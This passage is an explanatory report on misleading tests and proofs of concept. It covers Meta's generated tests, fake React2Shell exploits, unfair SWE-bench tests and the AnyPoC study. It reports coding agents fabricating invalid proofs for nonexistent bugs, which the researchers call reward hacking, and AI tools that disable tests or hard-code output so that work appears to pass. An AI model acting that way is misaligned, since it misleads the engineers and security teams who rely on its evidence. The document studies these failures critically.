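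Agreement among the rules, Llama's score and the panel was close to chance. Becker and colleagues take this to mean that each contributes different information, though noise would look similar. In support, they note that for dodgy-diff tests, all three flagged likely bugs more often on the changes that engineers rejected. For tests based on inferred intention, none showed a statistically reliable difference. The paper's conclusion mentions "strong agreement with human labels", which seems to overstate these results.

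### Asking about the behaviour instead of showing the test

When a weak catch survived the filters and a human reviewer thought it worth pursuing, the team sent the engineer a short chat message rather than a failing test to debug. The message described what had changed and asked whether the engineer had intended it. A typical message might say that an expression used to be true and is now false, and ask if that is expected.

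An engineer who meant to make the change can answer immediately. The engineers reported that dismissing a false alarm took no more than a few minutes, and only those surprised by the change needed to look at the test. Becker and colleagues argue that quick dismissals allow the system to send more doubtful reports, and so to catch more bugs. A question about the order of elements in a large data structure takes far longer to answer, so they would tolerate perhaps a tenth as many false alarms of that sort for each real bug. For this reason, the rules give a higher score to patterns that an engineer could dismiss quickly, so a report's score reflects how easily it can be dismissed as well as how likely it is to be a bug.

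The question also contains a weaker claim than a test marked "FAILED", since it only describes a difference between two versions, and the engineer decides whether that difference is a bug. The engineer usually knows far more about the purpose of the change than the model could infer from a title and a summary, and is unlikely to mistake a deliberate fix for a bug.

Meta has kept this approach as the system has grown. In a public description from February, Meta (2026) promises engineers reports on unexpected behaviour without their having to read or write test code. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October the tests had become part of the company's infrastructure. Meta still uses human review, but wants to involve engineers in fewer false alarms. Thummala and colleagues contrast the method with AI code review because a test demonstrates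 a concrete difference in behaviour. A working test does demonstrate this, but the difference isn't necessarily a bug.

If a broken mock caused the failure, however, the statement that a value "is now false" may be true only inside the test. Because the test is hidden, the engineer cannot tell this from the message, and may spend time looking for a change in behaviour that no user would see. The approach therefore relies on the filters and the human reviewers to remove such cases first.

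A more serious problem is that the engineer is judging their own work. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that no year divisible by 100 is a leap year, and changes the date parser accordingly. The system sends them a question about whether the parser should now reject 29 February 2000, which it used to accept. The engineer says yes, and the bug goes through. The question works well for side effects that the engineer overlooked, but poorly when they intended the new behaviour and were wrong about what is correct. For good candidates, the team also consulted the change's reviewers, which helps if the reviewers don't share the misunderstanding.

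Nobody measured how often engineers dismissed a real bug. The team analysed the four serious bugs in depth but reported no similar check on the 33 cases that did not become confirmed bugs, so the true share of bugs among the 41 could be higher than 19.5%. They also did not show the tests themselves to a comparison group of engineers, so their view that the question works better is based on experience. Tracking the 33 changes to see whether any later caused a failure would have given a first estimate of how many real bugs engineers dismissed.

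## Demonstrations that supplied their own vulnerability: React2Shell

On 3 December 2025, Meta disclosed CVE-2025-55182, a flaw in the popular website-building library React that most people call React2Shell. The flaw was in React Server Components, a feature that builds part of a page on the website's server instead of in the visitor's browser. An attacker could use it to run commands on the server without logging in, and it scored 10 out of 10 for severity. It also affected Next.js, a widely used framework built on React.

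Meta released a patch the same day. Security teams also wanted a proof of concept (PoC), partly to find out which of their own servers were vulnerable. *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025), a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, dates the first PoC to a few hours after the announcement. That PoC and others that soon followed ran and reported success, but they did not exercise the flaw. Davidson, who had discovered the flaw and reported it to Meta on 29 November, writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that the first working public PoC came about 30 hours after the disclosure.

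The instructions in *CVE-2025-55182-poc*, published by NOTOKComputers, show an example of what a reader saw. The reader types three commands to install the demonstration, start a server and attack it. The instructions describe the vulnerable code as "actual", and the server's file is named `server-realistic.js`. The expected output reports success twice, first when the server calculates 1+1 for the attacker and again when it reveals which user account it is running under. Revealing the account is a common way to prove that an attacker can run commands on a machine.

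### What the example server did

Miggo, a security company, analyzed one of these demonstrations. Normally, when a page on a Next.js site needs the server to run a function, for example to save a comment, the visitor's browser sends a request that identifies the function. Next.js refuses the request unless the function is on the server manifest, a list of the functions that browsers may request. Next.js generates this list automatically when a programmer builds the site.

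The demonstration did not attack a Next.js site. It came with its own small server, which worked like this:

1. The server loaded one of React's internal files directly. The file was genuine, and it was among those that Meta's patch changed.
2. In place of a real manifest, the server used a mock. The mock listed a function that runs any code it receives.
3. When a request arrived, the server passed it to an internal React function, along with the mock manifest. React looked up the requested function and found it on the list.
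4. The server called that function.

A few lines of invented Python have the same structure:

```python
def handle(name, text, permitted):
    """Run a function on the permitted list. Refuse all others."""
    if name not in permitted:
        return "refused"
    return permitted[name](text)

handle("run_code", "1+1", {"save_comment": save_comment})  # "refused"
handle("run_code", "1+1", {"run_code": eval})              # 2
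```

Python's `eval` evaluates whatever expression it receives. The first call uses the website's own list, and `handle` rejects the request. The second uses a list the attacker wrote, and the attacker's code runs. `handle` is not at fault, since it behaves as described in both cases.

Miggo's researchers ran the attack against ordinary Next.js applications on their own machines, and it had no effect. A real manifest does not need to include a built-in function for running code. It also identifies each function by a long scrambled string instead of a plain name, so an attacker would be very unlikely to guess a valid entry.

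This demonstration most resembles the misleading date-parser test `test_altered_table`, which changed the length of February and then failed because of the change. Both run real code in conditions that no user would create, so the instructions could accurately describe the code as "actual" vulnerable code. The oracle was also sound, because strangers should not be able to run commands on a web server. Unlike the broken mocks in Meta's unit tests, the mock here replaced the list that prevents strangers from running arbitrary code.

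Supplying a server is not suspicious in itself. *CVE-2025-55182*, from the security company Trend Micro, lists one PoC with its own test server among those that the company's researchers and others had validated. A reader has to find out whether the supplied server behaves like the ones people run in practice.

Miggo blames language models for these demonstrations, and Datadog describes some of the early PoCs as visibly AI-generated. Both judgments seem to rest on the code and its presentation, since neither company reports how the code was produced. Miggo compares the example server to the work of AI coding tools that disable tests or hard-code a program's output to make it appear to work. This explanation is plausible because a model can meet a request for a PoC that runs successfully without identifying the actual flaw, by building a server on which the attack succeeds, but a person in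 a hurry could make the same mistake.

### Davidson's criterion

At 03:25 UTC on 4 December, about twelve hours after the disclosure, Davidson posted a warning about invalid PoCs. He wrote that a PoC is not valid if it only works when the developer has explicitly let visitors use dangerous functions. His common examples were functions that run code, run system commands or write files. He said that offering these to strangers "would be dangerous no matter what".

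Raters can apply the same test well beyond React by asking whether the harm would occur on any system set up this way, even without the flaw. If it would, the demonstration is evidence about the setup, not the flaw. The Python example fails this test because the attack succeeds even when `handle` is correct.

The question is useful when no corrected version exists, because a rater can often answer it by reading the set-up. For React, a corrected version existed from the first day, so anyone could also have applied fail-to-pass by replacing the vulnerable React file in the example server with the patched one and running the attack again. If the attack still succeeded, it could not have depended on the flaw. Miggo's researchers reached much the same conclusion from the code. They noticed that the patch would not block access to a built-in function of this sort, so it would have fixed nothing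 if attackers could reach one that way.

Fail-to-pass would not always be enough, though. Suppose someone wrote a mock manifest with an entry that the patched code happened to reject. The attack would succeed before the patch and fail after it, even though no real site had such an entry. To rule this out, a rater also needs to run the attack on an ordinary, unpatched application. Datadog ran one of the working PoCs against a blank Next.js application built from the standard template, and the attack succeeded. Many real sites start from that template, so this test showed that the attack works on ordinary applications, which the example server could not show.

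A PoC that needs a particular configuration can still meet the criterion. React2Shell itself only affects servers that process React Server Components, so a valid PoC has to run against one of those. The patch removes the danger on such a server, but not on one whose owner has set it up to let strangers run code. A developer might conceivably have made that mistake, in which case the invalid demonstrations would have exposed a real problem in that developer's own site.

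### Who believed the demonstrations

Davidson's warning said that many of the invalid PoCs had already appeared in publications and in some vulnerability aggregators, which collect information about flaws from many sources. One surviving example is an entry in GCVE, an online vulnerability database. The entry has the type "published-proof-of-concept" and repeats a Telegram post that links to the first demonstration under the title "Real React Server Components RCE POC" (RCE stands for remote code execution). Someone who saw only the entry would have had no reason to doubt it.

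Sylvie Mayer, Davidson's research partner, recalls on sylvie.fyi that one fake PoC attracted a lot of attention on Twitter. Mayer was alarmed by the notification but found the PoC funny after reading its code. Several reputable sites reported it as real, and Mayer presumes they didn't check it. Mayer already had a working exploit, which hardly anyone else did, and so could recognise the fake by reading it.

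Miggo's researchers had more trouble. The demonstration did not match their understanding of the patched code and looked too simple for such a complicated mechanism. They began to wonder whether they had made a serious mistake, although their understanding was right on this point.

Their doubt was reasonable, because they had already followed one false lead. The patch was about 700 lines long and combined the fix with unrelated changes, which Miggo believes React's maintainers did to slow down attackers. One of the changes affected how React looks up functions, and Miggo's researchers at first thought it was the key change. They say researchers at Datadog did too. The invalid demonstrations used the same part of React, so anyone who compared one with the patch would have seen an apparent match. Similarly, some of the bad tests in SWT-Bench produced an error that resembled the bug report.

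Some readers did check the published exploits. On 4 December, Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) noted that several claimed to use the flaw but that nobody had successfully verified them. By 4:30 p.m. US Eastern time that day, the company had validated a working exploit. Rapid7 was also careful about its own product, whose first automatic check for the flaw reported only a "potential" vulnerability. The company replaced it with an ordinary check the next day.

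The invalid PoCs misled people outside the security industry too. Datadog's records of network traffic contain early attempts that used the first, non-functional PoC. Scanners switched to a working PoC once one appeared. Some of the scanning came from legitimate security companies, so not all of these attempts were attacks. Amazon's researchers also saw many attackers using PoCs that did not work, and one made 116 attempts in about an hour, according to The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say*. The bad PoCs may have wasted some of the attackers' time, though it is unclear from Amazon's account whether they were of the kind that Miggo analysed.

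### Counting the bad PoCs

The best-known count comes from VulnCheck, a company that reviews published exploits and sells the resulting data. Baines reports in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that by noon on 10 December the company had approved 128 exploits on GitHub and blocked 127. Until a working proof of concept appeared on the afternoon of 4 December, Baines judged, almost all of the first wave were useless AI-generated exploits.

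Baines describes the 127 blocked demonstrations as "broken, misleading, or otherwise unusable", which covers several kinds of fault, so 127 is not a count of demonstrations that supplied their own vulnerability. Trend Micro also warns of tools that secretly install malware or steal passwords. The only figure for demonstrations with a mocked manifest is Miggo's passing remark about one exploit and "a dozen of its copycats".

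The companies also disagree about the overall proportion of valid PoCs. Trend Micro identified about 145 public PoCs and concluded that most did not trigger the flaw, whereas VulnCheck approved half of those it reviewed. They may have looked at different collections or applied different standards. VulnCheck, for instance, approved some tools that check for the flaw without running commands.

A count of PoCs does not measure how many people each one misled. Even among the 128 that VulnCheck approved, 72 had no "stars", GitHub's version of a like, and 21 had only one. One fake that spread on Twitter probably did more damage than dozens that nobody opened.

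A large number of similar PoCs does not make any of them more credible, because copies of one example server provide no more evidence than the original. Months earlier, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025), in *The PoC Pollution Problem*, had advised security teams to compare several independent PoCs before relying on one. They added that an odd pattern shared by every available PoC probably comes from copying or AI generation.

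### How a false demonstration of a real flaw does harm

When a critic uses a misleading test to claim a bug that does not exist, someone wastes time investigating it. The React2Shell vulnerability was real, so anyone who believed an invalid demonstration and immediately installed the patch was still safe. But people who used the demonstration to decide whether they needed the patch could wrongly conclude that they didn't.

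The demonstration could mislead a security team in two ways. The team could run the attack against its own site, see nothing happen and conclude that the site was safe. Or it could read the demonstration, see that the attack required a dangerous function on the manifest, and check whether its own site's manifest included one. Next.js does not put such functions on the manifest, so a team with an ordinary Next.js site would find nothing wrong, but the real flaw did not require one. Miggo points out that a site could be vulnerable even if its developers had not written any functions for browsers to request.

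Suppose a company has 100 servers, 40 of which are vulnerable (these figures are invented). An invalid PoC gets no response from any of them, so all 100 appear safe, but each still has a 40% chance of being vulnerable. A valid check that detects 95% of vulnerable servers and raises no false alarms would flag 38 servers and clear 62. Only two of those 62, or about 3%, would be vulnerable. Each cleared server looks the same to the company in both cases, so it can only tell whether a check is valid by first trying it on a server that it knows to be vulnerable.

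Some of this harm did occur. Mayer saw scanning tools appear that wrongly reported sites as safe, and connects them with the fake PoC. The account does not name the tools or estimate how many people relied on them. Datadog's traffic records show that people aimed the non-working PoC at real sites, but not what they concluded when it failed.

The sources describe other effects only as possibilities. Davidson was concerned that invalid PoCs might cause false negatives, in which a check misses a vulnerable service, and leave people unprepared for a genuine PoC. Trend Micro lists a false sense of security among the things fake tools could cause. Both concerns are well founded, but neither source identifies a company that left a server unpatched because of an invalid demonstration and was then attacked. Such cases would be hard to find even if there were many, because few companies would want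 to publish them.

On the blog of the security company GreyNoise, h0wdy and hrbrmstr warned that engineers might base attack-detection rules on faulty PoCs and then miss the real attacks, but their example was hypothetical. Their two real cases, both involving flaws in Cisco products, concerned wasted effort. In one, h0wdy suspected that a PoC did not match the flaw it named, and thought that checking could have taken a whole day without help from researchers at VulnCheck.

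Even a short period of false confidence could have been harmful. By 5 December, the US government's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting React2Shell. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer security response team, describes a case in which several attackers exploited the flaw within a short time and defaced a website.

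Davidson cautioned that even good scanners could mislead in the opposite direction. Some hosting providers had added their own protections, so a scanner might report a vulnerable version of Next.js on a site that attackers could not exploit. He advised installing the patch when in doubt, since an unnecessary patch was a much smaller problem than a missed one.

An invalid PoC is not evidence against a flaw, but people who learned that a demonstration was fake could also overreact and decide that the flaw itself was exaggerated. Even without the PoC, Meta's announcement, the patch and the severity score were ample reason to act.

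Invalid PoCs have since become more common. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck's acceptance rate for exploits on GitHub fell from about 51% over the previous couple of years to about 45% in 2026, as of mid-August. Fake AI-generated PoCs were the second most common reason for rejection, after projects that contained no exploit. Judging by the number of stars, Peterson thinks few people fall for the fakes, but he believes many commercial security products import PoCs from GitHub as signs of risk without checking them. VulnCheck has an interest in this argument because it sells checked data, but if Peterson is right, a fake PoC can affect a company's security decisions even if nobody there has run it.

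Fakes also make attacks harder to recognise. In *Odd WebLogic Request. Possible CVE-2026-21962 Exploit Attempt or AI Slop?*, published in January, Ullrich (2026) described a suspicious request found during a search for attacks on a newly patched flaw in WebLogic, a server product. The request seemed related to the flaw, but it also matched an earlier PoC that looked like careless AI work.

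## Tests that check the wrong requirement: the audit of SWE-bench Verified

The React2Shell demonstrations ran on a server that no real site would use. A test can also mislead when it runs the real software under ordinary conditions and fails because of what the code does, if it checks for something nobody required. For example, `test_year_2000` expects the date parser to reject a day that existed. Rerunning it doesn't reveal the mistake, because it fails every time on every machine. Someone has to compare the test with the requirement, which often isn't written down.

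Misunderstood requirements accounted for only 4% of the unsuccessful tests in SWT-Bench. They are a much bigger problem in SWE-bench, the older benchmark that SWT-Bench adapts. Human developers wrote the SWE-bench tests, so this kind of error can occur without AI.

As in SWT-Bench, the model receives an issue (a bug report or request) that developers have already resolved, along with the code from before the repair. Here it has to write the repair, called a patch, without seeing the tests used to score it. Some are fail-to-pass tests that the developers wrote for their own repair, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else. If any test fails, the patch counts as wrong.

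A failing test is executable evidence that the patch does not resolve the issue, and the scoring program always counts it against the patch. But even a fail-to-pass test can reject a correct repair that differs from the developers' own.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unfair tasks. The company recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks, and three of them judged each task separately. The two main questions were whether the issue was too vague to be a fair test and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. The developers answered each on a scale from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more meant the task was unfit for use.

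OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reviewers gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The company discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total, accepting that some of those were probably fine. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

The screening seems to have helped. The best score for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose when comparing tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

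### The 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

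The audit found serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests, which require details that the task does not state | 49 | 35.5% |
| "Wide" tests, which check behaviour that the task does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other defects | 7 | 5.1% |
| All defective tasks | 82 | 59.4% |

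The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 defective tasks would be 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, since a model can pass an unfair test by luck or by remembering the developers' fix.

### A narrow test: the name of a function

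Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue behind the task pylint-4551 complains that pyreverse "does not read python type hints" and gives this example:

```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The hint `: str` means `a` should contain text. The person who reported the issue wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

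Suppose a programmer writes a function named `read_hint` that finds these hints, and uses it to label the diagram. The diagram now shows the type, as requested. But the task's tests contain this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The developers had named their function `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, and the programmer had no reason to choose it. Python cannot find `get_annotation`, so it stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file.

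In SWT-Bench, an error like this usually meant that the test was broken. Here, a rater could rerun the test on the developers' repair, see it pass and reasonably blame the programmer's patch, so the fail-to-pass check would make the misleading test more convincing.

### A wide test: three repairs and one request

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for a number *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue in sympy-18199, the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Both 17 × 17 and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, so 0 is a correct answer.

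A programmer could repair this with a check like the following:

```python
if a % p == 0:
    return 0
```

When *p* is prime, 0 is the only answer in this situation, so the check is enough. But the developers' change resolved three issues, only one of which the task quotes, and it also made the function work when *p* is not prime. When *p* = 4, for example, both 0 and 2 are square roots of 0, and the short check would miss the 2.

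The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Those failures show that the function lacks some features, but they are not evidence that the model failed to do what the issue asked.

### What the reviewers missed

One severe rating was enough to discard a task, so all three reviewers in 2024 must have considered each of the 82 defective tasks acceptable. They did so even though one of their two main questions was whether the tests would reject valid solutions.

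That question is hard to answer because reviewers must imagine solutions that nobody has written yet. In pylint-4551, the name `get_annotation` looks unremarkable until someone considers a patch that uses another name. The reviewers had time to study the code, but they were also not necessarily experts on the projects.

The engineers in 2026 had an easier job in some respects, because they reviewed only tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and each task had at least twice as many reviewers as in the earlier review. They may also have applied a stricter standard, treating some problems as serious that the earlier reviewers had rated as minor.

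The audit shows that people can miss many unfair tests even when they are looking for them. It does not measure overtrust, because OpenAI did not report how confident the 2024 reviewers were. The reviewers were also judging whether tests were fair, not whether to believe a critic who presents a failing test as proof of a bug.

Users of the benchmark had more reason for caution. The top-scoring model, at 80.9%, failed about 95 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82 defective tasks, and the top-scoring model also solved at most 31 of the 82, then at least 51 of its failures were on defective tasks. More than half of its failures would then be poor evidence of any weakness in the model.

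Passing an unfair test can be misleading too. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django 4.1. A model that had not been trained on that version could have written an equally good patch and failed the tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had screened all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and flagged 286. In follow-up reviews, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit.

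OpenAI's explanation applies to both benchmarks. Developers write tests to check a specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. They have no reason to make those tests accept every other correct solution.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Passing tests can also be poor evidence. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three tools' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed with their own fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used AI to write stricter tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

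METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) instead relied on project maintainers' judgment. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. This does not mean that half were incorrect, because maintainers can reject a patch that works. METR also points out that, unlike human developers, the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

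Stricter tests catch more bad patches but can also reject more good ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests depended on particular behaviour of the developers' repair. They corrected or removed those tests before reporting their main results.

Even the example Yu and colleagues use to introduce their method is debatable. In django-10973, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new way of passing it accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this step, and they fail a new test in which the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but their summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords. A programmer could reasonably object that passwords are text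 and that this test is too wide.

### A correct proof of an easier question

Mathematical proofs can have the same problem, even when a computer has checked every step. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved a statement of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

The problem starts with a set of different number bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of one number for each base, each with only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base.

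Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists two versions. Aristotle proved the one described above, which Erdős published in 1997. The second, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, also requires that the bases have no common factor and that each number in the sum end in a chosen number of zeros in its own base. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the first version allows 5 = 4 + 1 + 0, because 4 is written 11 in base 3. Under the second version, no combination adds up to 5.

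Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn (2025) started. Bloom confirmed the proof is correct, but said it settles the easier version and does not appear to help with the harder one. He suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation.

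Erdős did publish the easier question, so it is uncertain whether the formal statement failed to capture what he intended. But anyone who read "problem 124 solved" and thought of the 1996 question would have been misled, even though the proof was flawless. Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked for this check earlier in the same thread.

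### When the requirement is unclear

Sometimes there is no settled requirement to check a test against. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write tests that distinguish a patch from the developers' repair, and found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the developers' repair and all the test results. For about two-thirds of the patches they examined, a test showed that the patch and the repair behaved differently but did not establish that either behaviour was wrong.

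One example from the 2024 screening is scikit-learn-14520. A user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers could have made the setting work or removed it. They discussed this after the user wrote the issue and decided to phase the setting out. The test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on, so a patch that makes the setting work would fail, even though it might be what the user wanted.

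A critic can end up in the same position with new code. The description of the date parser says only that it reads "day/month/year", so suppose a critic attaches this test:

```python
def test_short_year():
    assert parse_date("01/01/24") == (2024, 1, 1)
```

The test fails because the parser returns the year 24, which is a bug if people use the parser for invoices but correct if they use it for dates in Roman history. Until someone decides what a two-digit year means, the failing test is a proposal about what the description should say. If the parser's owner accepts the proposal, the test becomes good evidence that the code needs to change.

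Raters should not treat every gap in a description as an open question, however, because nearby code and the project's conventions often show what a vague request means. For this reason, OpenAI gave its AI investigators access to each project's code in the SWE-Bench Pro audit. If every other function in the project reads 24 as 2024, the critic has a strong argument for `test_short_year`. If the critic cites those functions alongside the test, the rater can check the requirement as well as the failure.

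Even when a mismatch is clear, people can disagree about whether to blame the test or the task description. In the second audit, OpenAI renamed its category of "wide" tests "underspecified prompts", which moves the blame from the test to the description. In sympy-18199, either removing the extra tests or adding the two missing issues to the description would have fixed the mismatch. A rater judging whether a particular patch is acceptable cannot choose freely between these fixes, because the programmer had only the original description to work from.

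## Coding agents that produce proof for bugs that do not exist

Every bug in SWT-Bench was real. In the *AnyPoC* study (April 2026), Zhao and colleagues instead gave coding agents both true and false bug reports and counted how often the agents produced a PoC for a bug that didn't exist.

The 192 reports concerned seven large programs, including the web browsers Firefox and Chromium, the database SQLite, and OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. Half of the reports were true and half were false. In each half, 48 reports came from a bug-finding tool that the researchers had built around a language model, and 48 came from people who had reported bugs to the projects. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex. In each run, the agent received one report, the program's code and a command line where it could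 run any command. It had to produce a valid PoC or answer that none was possible.

### Three ways for a PoC to be invalid

Zhao and colleagues checked every PoC by hand. To count as valid, a PoC had to trigger the bug in the real program and leave concrete evidence, such as a crash or a difference between two runs. They list three reasons for rejecting a PoC, but don't say how many they rejected for each.

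One reason is that the PoC is a separate program that only imitates the system under test. Someone sent a PoC like this to the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. 7mkrooal (2025), in *("possible") UAF*, described a possible use-after-free bug in curl's library, libcurl. In a bug of this kind, a program gives up a piece of memory and then goes on using it. 7mkrooal, a self-described beginner who acknowledged help from AI, attached a demonstration in the programming language C. Shortened, it works like this:

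```c
/* has the same name as a function inside libcurl */
void cf_h2_proxy_ctx_free(struct cf_h2_proxy_ctx *c) { free(c); }

int main(void) {
    struct cf_h2_proxy_ctx *c = malloc(sizeof *c);
    c->stream_id = 12345;
    cf_h2_proxy_ctx_free(c);        /* gives up the memory */
    printf("%d\n", c->stream_id);   /* reads it anyway */
}
```

The program defines its own version of the libcurl function and never calls libcurl. The fault is in the last line of `main`, which 7mkrooal or the AI wrote for the demonstration. Anyone who follows the report's suggestion to run the program through Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, should get a genuine warning, but the fault is in the demonstration program and not in curl.

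Probably no one had run it. The Valgrind output in the report has rows of x's where the memory addresses should be. The report also gives the number left in memory as 54321, the original 12345 backwards, which is unlikely to happen by chance. curl's developers closed the report as not applicable. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project and posts as bagder, lists it among 36 such reports in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*.

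A PoC can also run the real program in a way no user would, for instance by calling internal functions directly, supplying invalid data or requiring unusual settings. Suppose a website uses the date parser from earlier, but visitors pick dates from a calendar, so the month is always between 1 and 12. A PoC that bypasses the calendar and passes the parser a month of 13 will crash it, but no visitor could do the same. React2Shell's example servers had a similar defect.

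The remaining reason is an execution error unrelated to the bug. *Buffer overflow in strcpy*, another report on Stenberg's list, may be an example. Its author blames curl for copying text past the end of the memory reserved for it. But the crash log shows that OpenSSL was loading its own configuration at the time, and the author explains this by saying that OpenSSL "just happens to be part of the stack trace". The log is poor evidence of a fault in curl, though it does not rule one out.

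### PoCs for 92 of 96 false reports

Claude Code offered an invalid proof of concept (PoC) for 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex offered one for 82. They declined the rest. Both agents offered a PoC only slightly more often when the bug was real, Claude Code for 94 of the 96 true reports and Codex for 87.

The existence of a PoC was therefore almost useless as evidence. Half of the reports were true, and a rater who believed every report for which Claude Code offered a PoC would have been right in 94 of 186 cases (50.5%). For Codex, the figure is 87 of 169 (51.5%). To learn more, the rater would have to open each PoC and work out what it did, which is the work a PoC is supposed to save.

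Among the PoCs for true reports, 51 of Claude Code's 94 and 40 of Codex's 87 were also invalid. As in SWT-Bench, a programmer who relied on an invalid one could look for a real bug in the wrong place. Some of the invalid PoCs may still have demonstrated the bug, because the researchers also rejected PoCs that reached it by an unrealistic route when ordinary use would have been enough.

Any PoC for a false report counted as invalid, so the 92 is the number of false reports that Claude Code didn't turn down. The result therefore depends on the reports being false. The researchers checked the 48 from their own tool by hand and took the other 48 from reports by people that the projects had rejected. Projects sometimes reject a report because the behaviour is intentional, as happened with two that the researchers submitted. A PoC for such a report can run the real program and show accurately what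 it does, and be wrong only about what the program is required to do. The researchers don't say how many reports were like this, but such reports can hardly account for the result, because Claude Code offered a PoC for 47 of the 48 false reports from the tool and 45 of the 48 from people.

### Is this reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking. In their account, training rewards language models for output that looks successful, so an agent that can't find a bug produces something that resembles a proof. Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

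The AnyPoC experiment does not establish that this happened. The agents had no automatic check to satisfy, because the researchers judged the PoCs by hand afterwards. The researchers also did not train any models, so they could not compare agents that had received different rewards.

Some of the agents may simply have been wrong. An agent given a confident description of a bug may assume the bug exists and write a small imitation to illustrate it. It may also lack the skill to build a real PoC for a program as large as Firefox and not realise that its attempt has failed. Many PoCs for true reports were also invalid, which suggests that lack of skill was part of the problem.

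But the agents could have declined and rarely did. The researchers also saw agents finish without having run their PoC properly. The best evidence that the agents were not simply unaware that the reports were false comes from AnyPoC, the system the researchers built as a remedy, in which the same models first decide whether a report is correct. The published totals imply that Opus 4.5 rejected 40 to 46 of the 96 false reports at that step, and GPT-5.2-Codex rejected 79 to 85. When asked to produce a PoC, they had declined only four and 14, respectively.

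Both models could therefore recognise many false reports, but the request for a PoC seems to have kept them from recognising these reports or from acting on that recognition. AnyPoC also spends about twice as much on each report, but extra spending alone does not explain the difference, because Claude Code declined only 12 of the 192 reports when the researchers ran it a second time on all of them.

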